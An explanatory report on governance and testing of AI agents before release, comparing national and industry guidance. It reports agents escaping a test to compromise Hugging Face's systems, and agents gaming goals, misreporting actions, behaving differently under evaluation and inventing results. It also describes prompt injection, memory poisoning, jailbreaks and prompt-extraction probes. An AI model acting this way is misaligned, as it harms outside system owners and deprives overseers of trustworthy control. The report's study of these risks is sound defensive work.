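# Governance criteria for evaluating agentic AI systems before release

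## What an AI agent is and what happens before its release

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it plan and take actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. The model is usually a large language model, the kind used in chatbots. People use agents to write software, handle correspondence and look for security flaws. Before a company releases a new model for this use, it tests what the model can do and how it behaves. These tests carry risks because the agent is already taking actions during them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a notice about its newest model, describes how agents running one of its cybersecurity tests compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

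### The parts of an agent

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it estimated that an AI agent could cut apartment hunting from six hours to under ten minutes, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. A chatbot can help only by producing text, such as neighbourhood suggestions or a draft message to a landlord, while the person does the searching, sending and booking. An agent could open the listing sites itself, discard the flats above the budget, write to the landlords and put the viewings in the person's calendar.

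An agent needs five parts to do this. The model interprets the listings and picks the next step. The harness is software that passes each chosen step to the right program, brings back the result and manages how much of the earlier work goes into the model's next input. The tools are the programs themselves, here a browser, an email account and a calendar. Memory holds what should outlast a single session, such as the flats the person has already rejected. Permissions determine which accounts the agent can use and what it can do in them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that security agencies from five countries wrote together in May 2026, has a similar list and adds that some agents can create sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

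Permissions deserve more attention than they usually get. An agent that can only read a calendar may run on the same model as one that can pay a deposit, but the second can lose someone a month's rent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can access everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

Someone may catch a chatbot's mistake before acting on the text, but an agent can act on its own mistake, for example by sending an email, before anyone notices. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), treats this ability to act directly on connected systems as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. It also complicates testing, because a result for the model alone does not establish what the same model can do with a better harness,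 more tools or a longer run.

Several organisations usually share responsibility for an agent. The developer trains the model. A vendor builds a product on it, such as a flat-hunting assistant that a property website sells. The operator, which some sources call the "deployer", puts the agent to work in its own environment, as a relocation firm might do for clients who are moving city. One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI trained Astra, runs it on its own code, and builds a line of always-on agents on it called "dots". In late September, it added an appendix on dots to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its main safety document for the model. Bengio and colleagues add cloud platforms and open-source projects to the list, and conclude that no single actor can ensure that an agent is reliable and secure.

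### One model from training to everyday use

Astra is a good example because OpenAI published dated notices along the way. The stages overlap in practice, and other developers may order them differently.

In training, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grading process strengthens whatever scored well. Some attempts involve working tools, so an agent can do damage long before the model is finished. At this point, OpenAI alone controls the model. The model is still learning to refuse harmful requests, so most of the protection comes from outside it, through isolated machines, network limits and monitoring. The people at risk are outsiders whose systems the agent might reach, and they usually do not know that training is under way. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back a large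 training run for future versions until 28 August.

Internal tests begin while training continues. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that results from the previous few days had left it unable to rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber ability, a level defined in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for risks of severe harm. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began isolating its test environments and restricting network and tool access. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The developer alone is still in control during these tests. Safeguards vary from one test to the next, and testers sometimes remove them on purpose. Outsiders are still at risk if an agent escapes, and so are users of any software in which it finds an unrepaired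 flaw.

Internal deployment is easy to overlook because the model is not yet on sale. It starts when the developer's own staff use the model for real work, in Astra's case as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation, a check on behaviour that the model must pass before internal use can begin. It also introduced a period of restricted use between that evaluation and wider availability inside the company. Monitors cover all of the model's tool use and page staff who can stop the work. An error would first affect OpenAI's own code and systems, then whatever those systems connect to.

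Outsiders also tested Astra before its release, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks; Irregular, a security firm; and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. In this kind of testing, the developer chooses which version a tester gets and for how long, and the tester chooses what to run. SecureBio received several versions, including one without the usual refusals on biology. UK AISI had little time and told OpenAI that this limited the depth of its analysis. An accident could also start on the tester's network instead of the developer's. Irregular reported working in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) with no public internet access, and OpenAI had promised to give its testing partners recommended security controls for the riskier runs.

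In the United States, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests models for the government under voluntary agreements with developers. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before deployment. President Trump has also signed an order that would give officials an early look of up to 30 days at powerful new models, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*.

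On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", while keeping the existing legal definition for now. *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, in Hindustan Times, gives the order's full text. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then took the name that heads its current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Documents from before and after the change therefore use different names for the same centre and the same technology.

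The limited release began on 3 September, when some cybersecurity customers got access. OpenAI planned to admit a small group of testers for the most advanced cyber work, and later to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A limited release can therefore give a few people more of the model's dangerous ability than everyone else gets later. Choosing who gets access helps prevent misuse that refusals would prevent elsewhere. Customers now decide what the model works on, though OpenAI can still cut them off. If OpenAI chooses customers badly, the likely victims are the owners of systems that a customer, or someone using a customer's account, attacks.

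Astra's general release covers most paying customers, but Gulf News reports that users on the free tier and the cheapest plan get no access. The full set of safeguards is on. Astra is trained to refuse harmful requests, classifiers screen for cyber misuse, and a separate monitor looks for unauthorised actions. All three can fail. In OpenAI's tests with cyber "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may have to review the action before it goes ahead. If the task is running in another company's software through OpenAI's programming interface (API), it stops. OpenAI warns that legitimate work will sometimes stop too. After general release, harm can reach users themselves as well as anyone whom a user, or an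 agent that goes wrong, might target.

Then an operator adopts the agent, connects it to mail, files or payments, and sets its permissions. The developer may still monitor the agent, but only the operator can say which payments it would have approved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. In their example, an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and approves payments without setting off an alert. The operator bears the loss, and quite possibly its suppliers and customers do too.

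### Why developers test with safeguards reduced

Some of the tests before release were deliberately run with Astra's refusals and filters at their weakest. If a developer tests whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon and the model refuses to answer, the test measures the refusal and shows little about what the model knows. That knowledge still matters, because a user may later find a jailbreak, or a thief may copy the model and train the refusals away.

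How testers count refusals can determine whether a model reaches a warning level. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how that people normally pick up in a laboratory, and OpenAI treats a score of 80%, a baseline from human experts, as a warning level. Astra scored 63.33%, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Testing a version that does not refuse removes much of this uncertainty, which is why SecureBio did so. SecureBio also ran its capability tests with OpenAI's production classifiers off. For tests of behaviour, testers can set safeguards to monitor without blocking, so that they can count what a model attempts.

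Finding the upper limit of a model's capabilities, which researchers call capability elicitation, also requires giving the model more resources. In one assessment, OpenAI had Astra try to break into a hardened web browser, with web access and up to 64 sub-agents. Human experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, so a test that stopped after one day would have recorded a failure. The experts then determined that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the commercial version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

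OpenAI says that even results like these are a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. Testers aim for the upper limit but cannot be sure they have reached it.

"High-capacity internal testing" here means a developer testing its most capable model at or near full strength, with long tasks, a lot of computing power, many agents or reduced safeguards. The term is a description, not an official category, and has no fixed minimum number of hours or agents. It clearly covers the browser assessment but not a short multiple-choice quiz given to the same model without tools. The distinction matters because the conditions under which a developer learns most about a model are also those under which a containment failure could do the most damage.

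### Guidance, standards, criteria and legal duties

Writers on AI governance often use "standard" for any document with recommendations in it. That blurs the question of who has to comply.

Guidance is advice that an organisation can usually ignore without penalty. In joint guidance, for instance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A technical standard is a specification that a recognised body has agreed on and published in enough detail for someone to check whether an organisation conforms. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and auditors can certify that an organisation meets them. Conforming is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. There is not yet much to conform to for agents in particular, and the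 same agencies describe the relevant standards as immature.

A criterion is a condition, fixed in advance, that evidence can meet or fail. For example, a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber ability if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. This is specific enough to design tests around, although "many" leaves room for argument. OpenAI wrote the criterion it has to satisfy, and can change it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026, with Astra close to release, that it was rewriting the whole framework.

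A legal duty binds a developer whether or not it agrees. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The same criterion can appear in advice, a standard or a statute. OpenAI's rule that Astra must pass an alignment check before staff can use it is company policy, so OpenAI could drop it unless a legislature made it law.

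## What guidance on adopting AI agents covers

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is not binding, but the agencies that wrote it give it some weight. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency in the United States, and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These six agencies defend networks, and they mostly treat an agent as another networked system that someone could attack or misconfigure. They advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks rather than build a separate discipline for AI.

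The agencies write for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or operates an agent. They aim the design advice mainly at developers, the development advice at developers and vendors, and the advice on deployment and operation at vendors and operators. They use "developer" loosely, since much of the design advice would suit a firm that builds agents on someone else's model.

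In their introduction, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but they also observe that agents increasingly work across critical infrastructure and defence. In their conclusion they soften "only" to "beginning with", and elsewhere they offer many controls for dangerous actions, such as deleting critical records, that an organisation following the strict version would hardly need. They probably mean that everyone should start with low-risk work and stay there until security practices and tests improve. The agencies never define low risk, but they advise classifying each action by its impact, its likelihood and how easily someone could reverse it. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs to exist at all, because dropping it may be safer than automating it.

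### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five classes and illustrate each with a hypothetical scenario.

Privilege risks come first, because an agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do. An attacker can steal the secret keys that agents use to identify themselves, most easily when an organisation shares a key among several agents or never changes it. A user with few rights can also attack without stealing a key, by wording a request so that an agent with many rights carries it out. Security researchers call this the "confused deputy" pattern.

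Design and configuration risks come from choices made before the agent starts work. In the agencies' example, a company sets up an agent to sort support tickets and look up accounts, and adds another firm's scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over that component. The agent keeps using permission decisions it stored at start-up, so it runs account functions that should need a fresh check every time. Because the company has not separated its agents properly, the attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

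Behaviour risks arise when the agent itself acts in ways nobody wanted. An agent told to keep a server running might switch off security updates because they require a restart. The agent meets the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. The agencies also warn that agents may misreport what they have done or behave differently during an evaluation. Their main scenario is a weaker example because it could just as well count as a privilege risk. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks an agent that installs software patches to tidy up the firewall logs as well, and the agent deletes them. The agent did what it was told, and narrower permissions would have stopped it.

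Structural risks arise when agents and tools depend on one another. A small flaw in coordination can lead several agents to keep replanning and passing vague subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system. The agencies point out that no single bug explains such a failure. They also say that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an attacker can publish a malicious tool under a familiar name and describe it well to get it chosen.

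Accountability risks concern what happens after an error. Suppose three agents help approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each agent worked within a narrow scope, the logs are in different places, and the same prompt may not produce the same action twice. The organisation may not be able to tell which component caused the error, let alone who should answer for it.

### Controls at each stage

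The agencies make more than a hundred recommendations for the four stages from design to operation. The recommendations are not ranked, so a small firm has to work out which ones are essential.

For the design stage, the guidance recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, listing that identity in a registry, and making systems refuse any unlisted agent. It also advises developers to define the paths an agent's planning can take, so that an agent approved for low-risk tasks cannot move on to riskier ones on its own. For development, it recommends testing, filtering inputs for hidden instructions, checking components from other firms, and keeping earlier versions so that a team can return to one that worked as intended.

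Operators should deploy an agent in phases, expanding its access and autonomy as they learn its limits. An uncertain agent should stop and ask a person. The agencies also recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first one carries them out, and running agents in isolated environments where they have no write access to logs.

Once the agent is running, operators should monitor its internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. A person should approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are, and the agencies specifically warn against leaving that decision to the agent. They also recommend "just-in-time" credentials for privileged actions, which the system issues when the agent needs them, and rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks.

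### The procurement agent, step by step

The procurement scenario from the previous section is a useful test of this advice because the failure has several stages and could have been stopped at any of them. The agencies don't match controls to stages, so the table below does this, drawing on their recommendations. Its last column gives the condition each control depends on, which the agencies mostly leave unstated.

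| Step in the failure | Recommended control | What the control depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation gives the agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once | Least privilege, separate roles for reading and acting, regular audits of privileges | Someone has worked out what the agent needs |
| Other agents start to trust its outputs without checking | Strict limits on handoffs between agents, checks of critical outputs against several sources | The other sources do not rely on the same agent |
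| An attacker compromises a low-risk tool | An approved list of tools and versions, with regular checks that they are still secure | The checks can find a flaw in a tool already on the list |
| The attacker inherits the agent's privileges | Short-lived credentials, a central policy check on every request | The policy takes account of where the request came from |
| The attacker changes contracts and approves payments | Human approval before any high-impact action | The approver sees the original contract and payment details |
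| The logs look normal and nobody notices | Independent monitors, records of which tools the agent used and what they returned | The monitors know what normal purchasing looks like |

The first control, limiting the agent's access, reduces the risk most. If the agent can read contracts and draft payments but cannot approve them, an attacker who takes it over cannot approve them either. However, the organisation gave the agent broad access "to reduce friction", so somebody will notice the inconvenience of narrower access every day, while the benefit shows up only in an attack.

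The fourth step is the hardest to block. Much of the advice on identity, such as requiring fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged call, helps against impostors, but here the request comes from the real agent, which passes every identity check. The system has to determine on whose behalf the agent is acting and whether that person or tool has the right to make the request. The agencies recommend checking every request but leave the operator to write the rules for which ones to allow.

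Human approval is the last control before the money is sent. It fails if the approver relies on a summary that the compromised agent wrote, or approves fifty requests a day without reading them. Monitoring may catch the fraud afterwards and could limit it to one payment.

### What the agencies say about testing

The document gives advice on testing in several places. The agencies recommend building test scenarios from threat models, which are structured descriptions of who might attack a system and how. They say the scenarios should include edge cases beyond the conditions the agent encountered in training. For the procurement agent, one scenario might be a supplier's invoice containing hidden instructions.

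They also recommend capability elicitation. Testers can run the same prompt several times and keep the best answer ("best-of-N" sampling), prompt the model to reason in several steps, or let it use more computing power before it answers. If an agent succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, running twenty independent attempts instead of one raises the chance of detecting that ability from 10% to about 88%.

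The agencies also want agents tested at different levels of autonomy, with different tools, models and resources, such as web search or the ability to run code, and both with and without other agents present. They want testers to vary the timing of the evaluation too, probably because of their concern that agents behave differently under evaluation, though they don't connect the two.

The guidance advises testing an agent in a sandbox before it goes into production and having a red team, a group that plays the attacker, look for loopholes. It also mentions simulations in which several agents are attacked at once, and "chaos testing", which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest performs. Capability evaluations should continue throughout development. Once the agent is in use, operators should regularly assess whether it can get past guardrails, monitors, input filters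 and human approval. This last recommendation is hard for an ordinary company to follow, because it means treating a working business tool as a possible adversary.

The agencies acknowledge that many evaluation methods for agent security are "still evolving". Small changes in wording can alter the results, which also vary between scenarios, and the tests only partly capture real conditions. These weaknesses can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. The agencies ask researchers for better methods and for benchmark datasets that represent realistic uses, and ask everyone to share findings.

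This admission undermines the agencies' advice on phased deployment, under which operators should use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's scope. If evaluation cannot yet validate an agent reliably, it is a shaky basis for that decision. The agencies' best answer is their advice to keep agents on low-risk tasks, where a misleading test result does little harm. That restriction therefore looks more like a consequence of the state of testing than excessive caution. It does not help developers, who have to test dangerous abilities directly.

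### The Australian Government's testing criteria

The Australian Government has published an addendum on agents to its AI technical standard, which applies to its own departments and agencies. The cyber security guidance lists recommended practices, while the addendum lists numbered criteria under the words "Agencies must". Criterion AGT.6.1 requires agencies to test agents "for robustness against unexpected inputs or scenarios".

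The list under that heading includes measurements, such as how often each agent completes its task and how the system performs as tasks become more complex. It also includes properties to confirm, such as whether agents stay within their access controls and whether someone can trace their decisions. One item is a design feature that lets agents evaluate their own output in a second stage of reasoning.

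The addendum is more specific about method. It describes "ground truth" evaluation, in which testers run the agent on inputs with known correct outputs and score how well its outputs match. Two of the suggested scores are precision, the share of the agent's positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of the true cases that it finds. Suppose an agency tests an invoice-checking agent on 200 invoices, 20 of which are fraudulent. The agent flags 25 as suspicious, and 15 of those are fraudulent. Its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%, because it missed five of the fraudulent invoices. The addendum also recommends testing robustness in adversarial situations with simple, easily measured metrics, but it does not specify any.

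Three further criteria cover the agent's surroundings. AGT.6.2 covers whether the agent picks the right tool and passes it accurate values, and whether the tool recovers from faults. AGT.6.3 covers the environment, including the boundaries meant to limit the agent's actions. AGT.6.4 covers memory, including whether the agent retrieves stored information accurately. This breakdown helps a team identify what to repair, such as when the agent chooses the right tool but sends it the wrong account number.

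### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has done more than the others to show how the advice works in practice. The government launched its framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to a ministry press release, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is 1.5, updated on 5 June after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

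IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it can decide for itself what to do, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that can access every file but must follow a fixed procedure has a large action-space and little autonomy. An organisation can reduce risk by limiting either.

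The cyber security agencies do not define low risk, but one of the case studies comes close to doing so. Dayos, a company that automates business software, scored every type of IT support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier, where the agent acts without an engineer and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent takes no part in the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. The account comes from Dayos itself and reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees, but no error rate.

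IMDA prefers limits enforced by software to those that exist only in the agent's instructions. If an agent should not use a tool, its access controls should make the tool unavailable, because a prompt can fail. IMDA also focuses more than the cyber security agencies on whether human approval works. People who supervise a reliable system tend to stop checking it, which researchers call automation bias. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A very low rejection rate may mean that the agent is excellent or that reviewers are not reading its proposals.

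IMDA recommends testing before deployment whether an agent completes its task, follows policy and refers the right decisions to a person. Testers should also check that it calls the right tools in the right order, with the right inputs and permissions, and that it handles errors. They should examine the whole sequence of steps, test agents alone and together, and repeat tests with small variations. The test environment should resemble production as closely as possible, but IMDA warns testers to weigh realism against the risk of giving an agent real tools too early.

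Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested whether an internal system at City Developments Limited, a property company, would reveal information to staff who had no right to it. The test covered seven user accounts and four areas of the business. Knovel logged in with restricted accounts and held long conversations that gradually approached forbidden subjects. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's revenue for the last quarter. Knovel then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. It also gave the system partly correct versions of its own hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the gaps. The test is specific enough that another firm could repeat it, and a leak would be easy to recognise.

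Google and three Singaporean government bodies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent helped citizens apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application did not need. From its logged reasoning, the testers found that it sometimes judged those details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it knew. They could have missed this if they had scored only whether the agent completed applications. In a separate test of an agent that questions other companies' chatbots, a malicious chatbot could sometimes send the agent to an arbitrary web address.

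IMDA recommends that organisations roll out agents gradually after testing. They can control the rollout by limiting which users, tools or systems are included. Singapore's Government Technology Agency began rolling out coding assistants this way in October 2025, starting with its own staff and low-risk systems and blocking connections to outside tools. It is now starting to extend access to other government agencies, with vendors and contractors to follow.

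### The OWASP list of agent risks

Testers who build scenarios from threat models can use the list of threats in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025), a community led by a nonprofit foundation. More than 100 people from research and industry contributed to the list, and its reviewers included people from NIST and the European Commission.

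Microsoft's post *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises all ten risks and promotes the company's own products as remedies. Three are ways an attacker can subvert an agent: hijacking its goal through planted instructions, poisoning its memory, and getting it to run code it should not run. Four arise from an agent's connections: misused tools, compromised components from suppliers, insecure messages between agents, and failures that spread from one agent to the next. Two others are abuse of identity and privileges, which the cyber security agencies discuss at length, and abuse of a person's trust to win approval for something unsafe. The tenth is "rogue agents", which drift beyond their intended scope or come under an attacker's control. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the term mainly for compromised agents.

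Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the ten risks they list are "not theoretical". They name an incident for six of them, including EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. They name none for abuse of identity, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures or exploitation of human trust. Those four risks may be just as real, but the post offers less evidence for them.

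OWASP's main contribution to the shared advice is the principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The principle extends least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, to what the agent can decide. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* says remedies for goal hijacking include treating all natural-language input as untrusted and checking the intent of the user and the agent before high-impact actions.

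Testers can easily turn a risk on the list into a test. For memory poisoning, a tester could plant a false note about a supplier's bank account in one session and see whether the agent acts on it in the next. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's work for this kind of threat modelling. They also criticise existing frameworks for missing some attacks specific to agents, but the OWASP list they name there is the one for language models. The newer list for agents appears only among their further resources.

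### AWS on releasing changes

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells tools for building and testing agents, and its *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* recommends several of them. The advice is still useful because it covers changes to agents already in use in more detail than the government documents do. After a change to the prompt, tools or model, earlier test results may no longer apply.

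AWS describes four layers of testing. Unit tests check single components, integration tests check that components work together, and end-to-end tests run a whole task. In shadow testing, the fourth layer, a new version runs alongside the one in use, and the team investigates where the two differ. This exposes the agent to the odd requests that real users make. Shadow testing is harder with an agent than with ordinary software, because a shadow copy of a payments agent, for example, must not make real payments, so the team has to give it dummy tools. The comparison then becomes less informative once later steps depend on what a real payment would have changed.

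The riskier a change is, the more approval it should need. Small changes go through automated checks, while subject experts and business owners review those that increase an agent's autonomy. Each team should also be able to restore the previous version of the prompt, the tools or the model, and should rehearse doing so. AWS warns that a team that has never practised may discover during an incident that the old files are missing or that nobody has permission to restore them.

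AWS arranges these practices in five levels of maturity. At the first level, teams test an agent once, on easy cases, and approve releases by email or chat. At the fourth, they continuously evaluate a sample of live interactions, and a score below a set threshold triggers an automatic rollback to the earlier version. At the fifth, they test the rollback every quarter. AWS also warns against test sets that nobody updates, since scores can stay high while the agent fails in new ways.

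### Where the advice agrees, and how specific the tests are

The documents overlap on access, autonomy, human review and logging. The cyber security agencies, IMDA and OWASP all recommend least privilege, and the Australian Government requires a check that agents stay within their access controls. The agencies and IMDA want autonomy to grow in stages and a person to approve high-impact actions as they arise. OWASP's principle of least agency would keep autonomy to a minimum throughout, and AWS requires human review when a team changes the agent. On logging, the agencies would keep agents from writing to the logs, IMDA wants records that nobody can delete, the Australian addendum asks for traceable decisions, and AWS uses traces to explain differences between versions.

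This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the sources are not fully independent. The agencies refer readers to OWASP, and IMDA cites both OWASP and AWS. Most of the shared advice also comes from ordinary computer security, where it has a long record. That record is a reason to follow the advice, but it does not establish how well the same controls work on a system that can plan its way round an obstacle.

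The differences are clearest in testing. A team following the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would test the procurement agent by simulating a compromised tool, then repeat the test with more and less autonomy, but it would have to choose its own measures. Under AGT.6.1, the team would prepare invoices with known answers and calculate precision and recall. Following IMDA's advice, it would also check whether the agent referred large payments to a person, and it could use the Knovel test as an example of how to find leaks. Under AWS's guidance, it would compare the new version with the old one on live requests and prepare to switch back.

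None of this guidance specifies what score is good enough. The Australian addendum requires a robustness test, but an agent with 75% recall and one with 99% recall could both have undergone it. AWS uses thresholds and leaves their values to each team. In one of IMDA's case studies, Cyber Sierra stops its questionnaire agent if an answer misses the passing threshold on two separate checks after three attempts, but the case study does not give the threshold. Leaving the number to the operator is reasonable for low-risk work, since only the operator knows what five missed invoices would cost. But because AGT.6.1 sets no pass mark, it is a duty to run a test rather than a criterion in the sense used here, despite its name.

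## What the guidance leaves out about testing inside the developer

Suppose a developer wants to know how well a new model, stronger than any it has sold, can break into computer systems. A team removes the model's refusals, turns off the filters and plans to run a few hundred copies on hacking exercises for a week. The team might reasonably consult the advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which is written for developers as well as operators.

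Some of that advice, such as using sandboxes and red teams, would help. But before a test starts, the team has to know whether it could hurt anyone outside the company, how to contain it, who can authorise it, what result should end it, which outsiders should check it and whom to tell if it goes wrong. The team also needs to know whether the rules for deployed agents apply once colleagues start using the model for real work. The agencies answer most of these questions only in part, and some not at all.

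### Seven questions about one test

The agencies come closest to discussing harm to outsiders in their advice on training, where they want agents to learn in simulated environments "without causing real security harm". In an appendix on general security, they also advise organisations to use only components whose risks, including "possible external effects", the owner understands and accepts. They know that harm can spread, but their advice lets the owner accept risks for people it has not asked, and they never discuss whether an evaluation could itself harm outsiders.

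For containment, the agencies recommend "sandbox environments" for testing and mechanisms that "limit the blast radius of unexpected behaviours". They do not specify how strong a sandbox should be, whether it can have any route to the internet, or how to check it. A team testing a customer-support agent could probably fill in those details. A team testing a model that is good at finding software flaws has a harder problem, because the sandbox is also software. None of the elicitation methods the agencies name involves removing a model's refusals, so the agencies offer no extra precautions for doing so. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

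The agencies write a good deal about approving an agent's actions, but not about approving tests of the agent. They also want organisations to define "legal accountability and risk ownership" in their policies. A developer could extend this by naming a risk owner for every test, though the agencies do not suggest it. They do not consider whether the team that wants a test's result should be allowed to approve the run.

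The most useful recommendation for stopping a test is to use "trigger-action protocols" that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. But capability tests are meant to find unexpected behaviour, so the team has to decide beforehand which behaviour should stop the test. An odd route through an exercise is a useful finding, but someone should end the run if the agent starts scanning a computer outside the exercise. The agencies offer no help with drawing this line, and they don't name a result at which a developer should pause and improve its security before testing further.

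The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "regular third-party reviews of privileged architectures". A reviewer who examined the test environment as a privileged architecture might well notice a badly isolated machine. But this recommendation is in the advice for vendors and operators, and it covers how systems and permissions are arranged, not the test plan or the results. The agencies also don't say who counts as a third party or what happens if the reviewer objects.

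The agencies want organisations to have procedures to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise". "Compromise" suggests that an attacker has taken over the agent, but nobody had done so in the Hugging Face breach. The agencies encourage organisations to share intelligence with trusted partners, but they do not advise a developer whose agent has entered someone else's system to warn the owner. The nearest thing to such advice is a telephone number on the last page for reporting cyber security incidents to the Australian authorities.

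The agencies answer the question of internal deployment best, though only by implication. A developer whose staff use its agent is also an operator, so the advice for operators applies. Under that advice, organisations should never grant an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk tasks. Taken literally, these rules would both prohibit a developer from letting its newest model edit the code for training the next one. The agencies probably did not have this case in mind, since they never mention unreleased models.

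### The argument against starting at release

In January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that checks before release are not enough. It compared these checks with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which work because the main danger is to the buyer. A powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, because someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue a goal nobody gave it. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any harm staff have already done with the model.

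METR called testing before release "likely a necessary measure", but it also wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to put more effort into security, monitoring and openness about their plans. It pointed out that training is harder to undo than release, because a model withdrawn from customers can still be stolen from the company's servers.

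Three months later, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, developed the idea at greater length in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They defined internal deployment as making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization", and found that its governance "appears absent". They also predicted that companies would keep their best models to themselves for longer, both to automate their own research and to stop rivals from using them.

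The argument has three premises: an agent that takes actions can do harm wherever it runs; the strongest models, with the weakest safeguards, run inside developers; and adoption guidance takes effect only when an operator buys or deploys an agent. If all three are true, governance that starts at release may start after some of the harm has happened. Toh (2026) draws the same conclusion for lawmakers in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, arguing that they need to cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

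### Harm wherever an agent runs

Companies in many industries stress-test unreleased products without anyone objecting. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes a hypothetical in which General Motors lets employees drive souped-up trucks in a closed arena, with engines that work only there. The drivers might hurt themselves, but nobody outside would notice. In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, instead uses the comparison of an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were not passengers.

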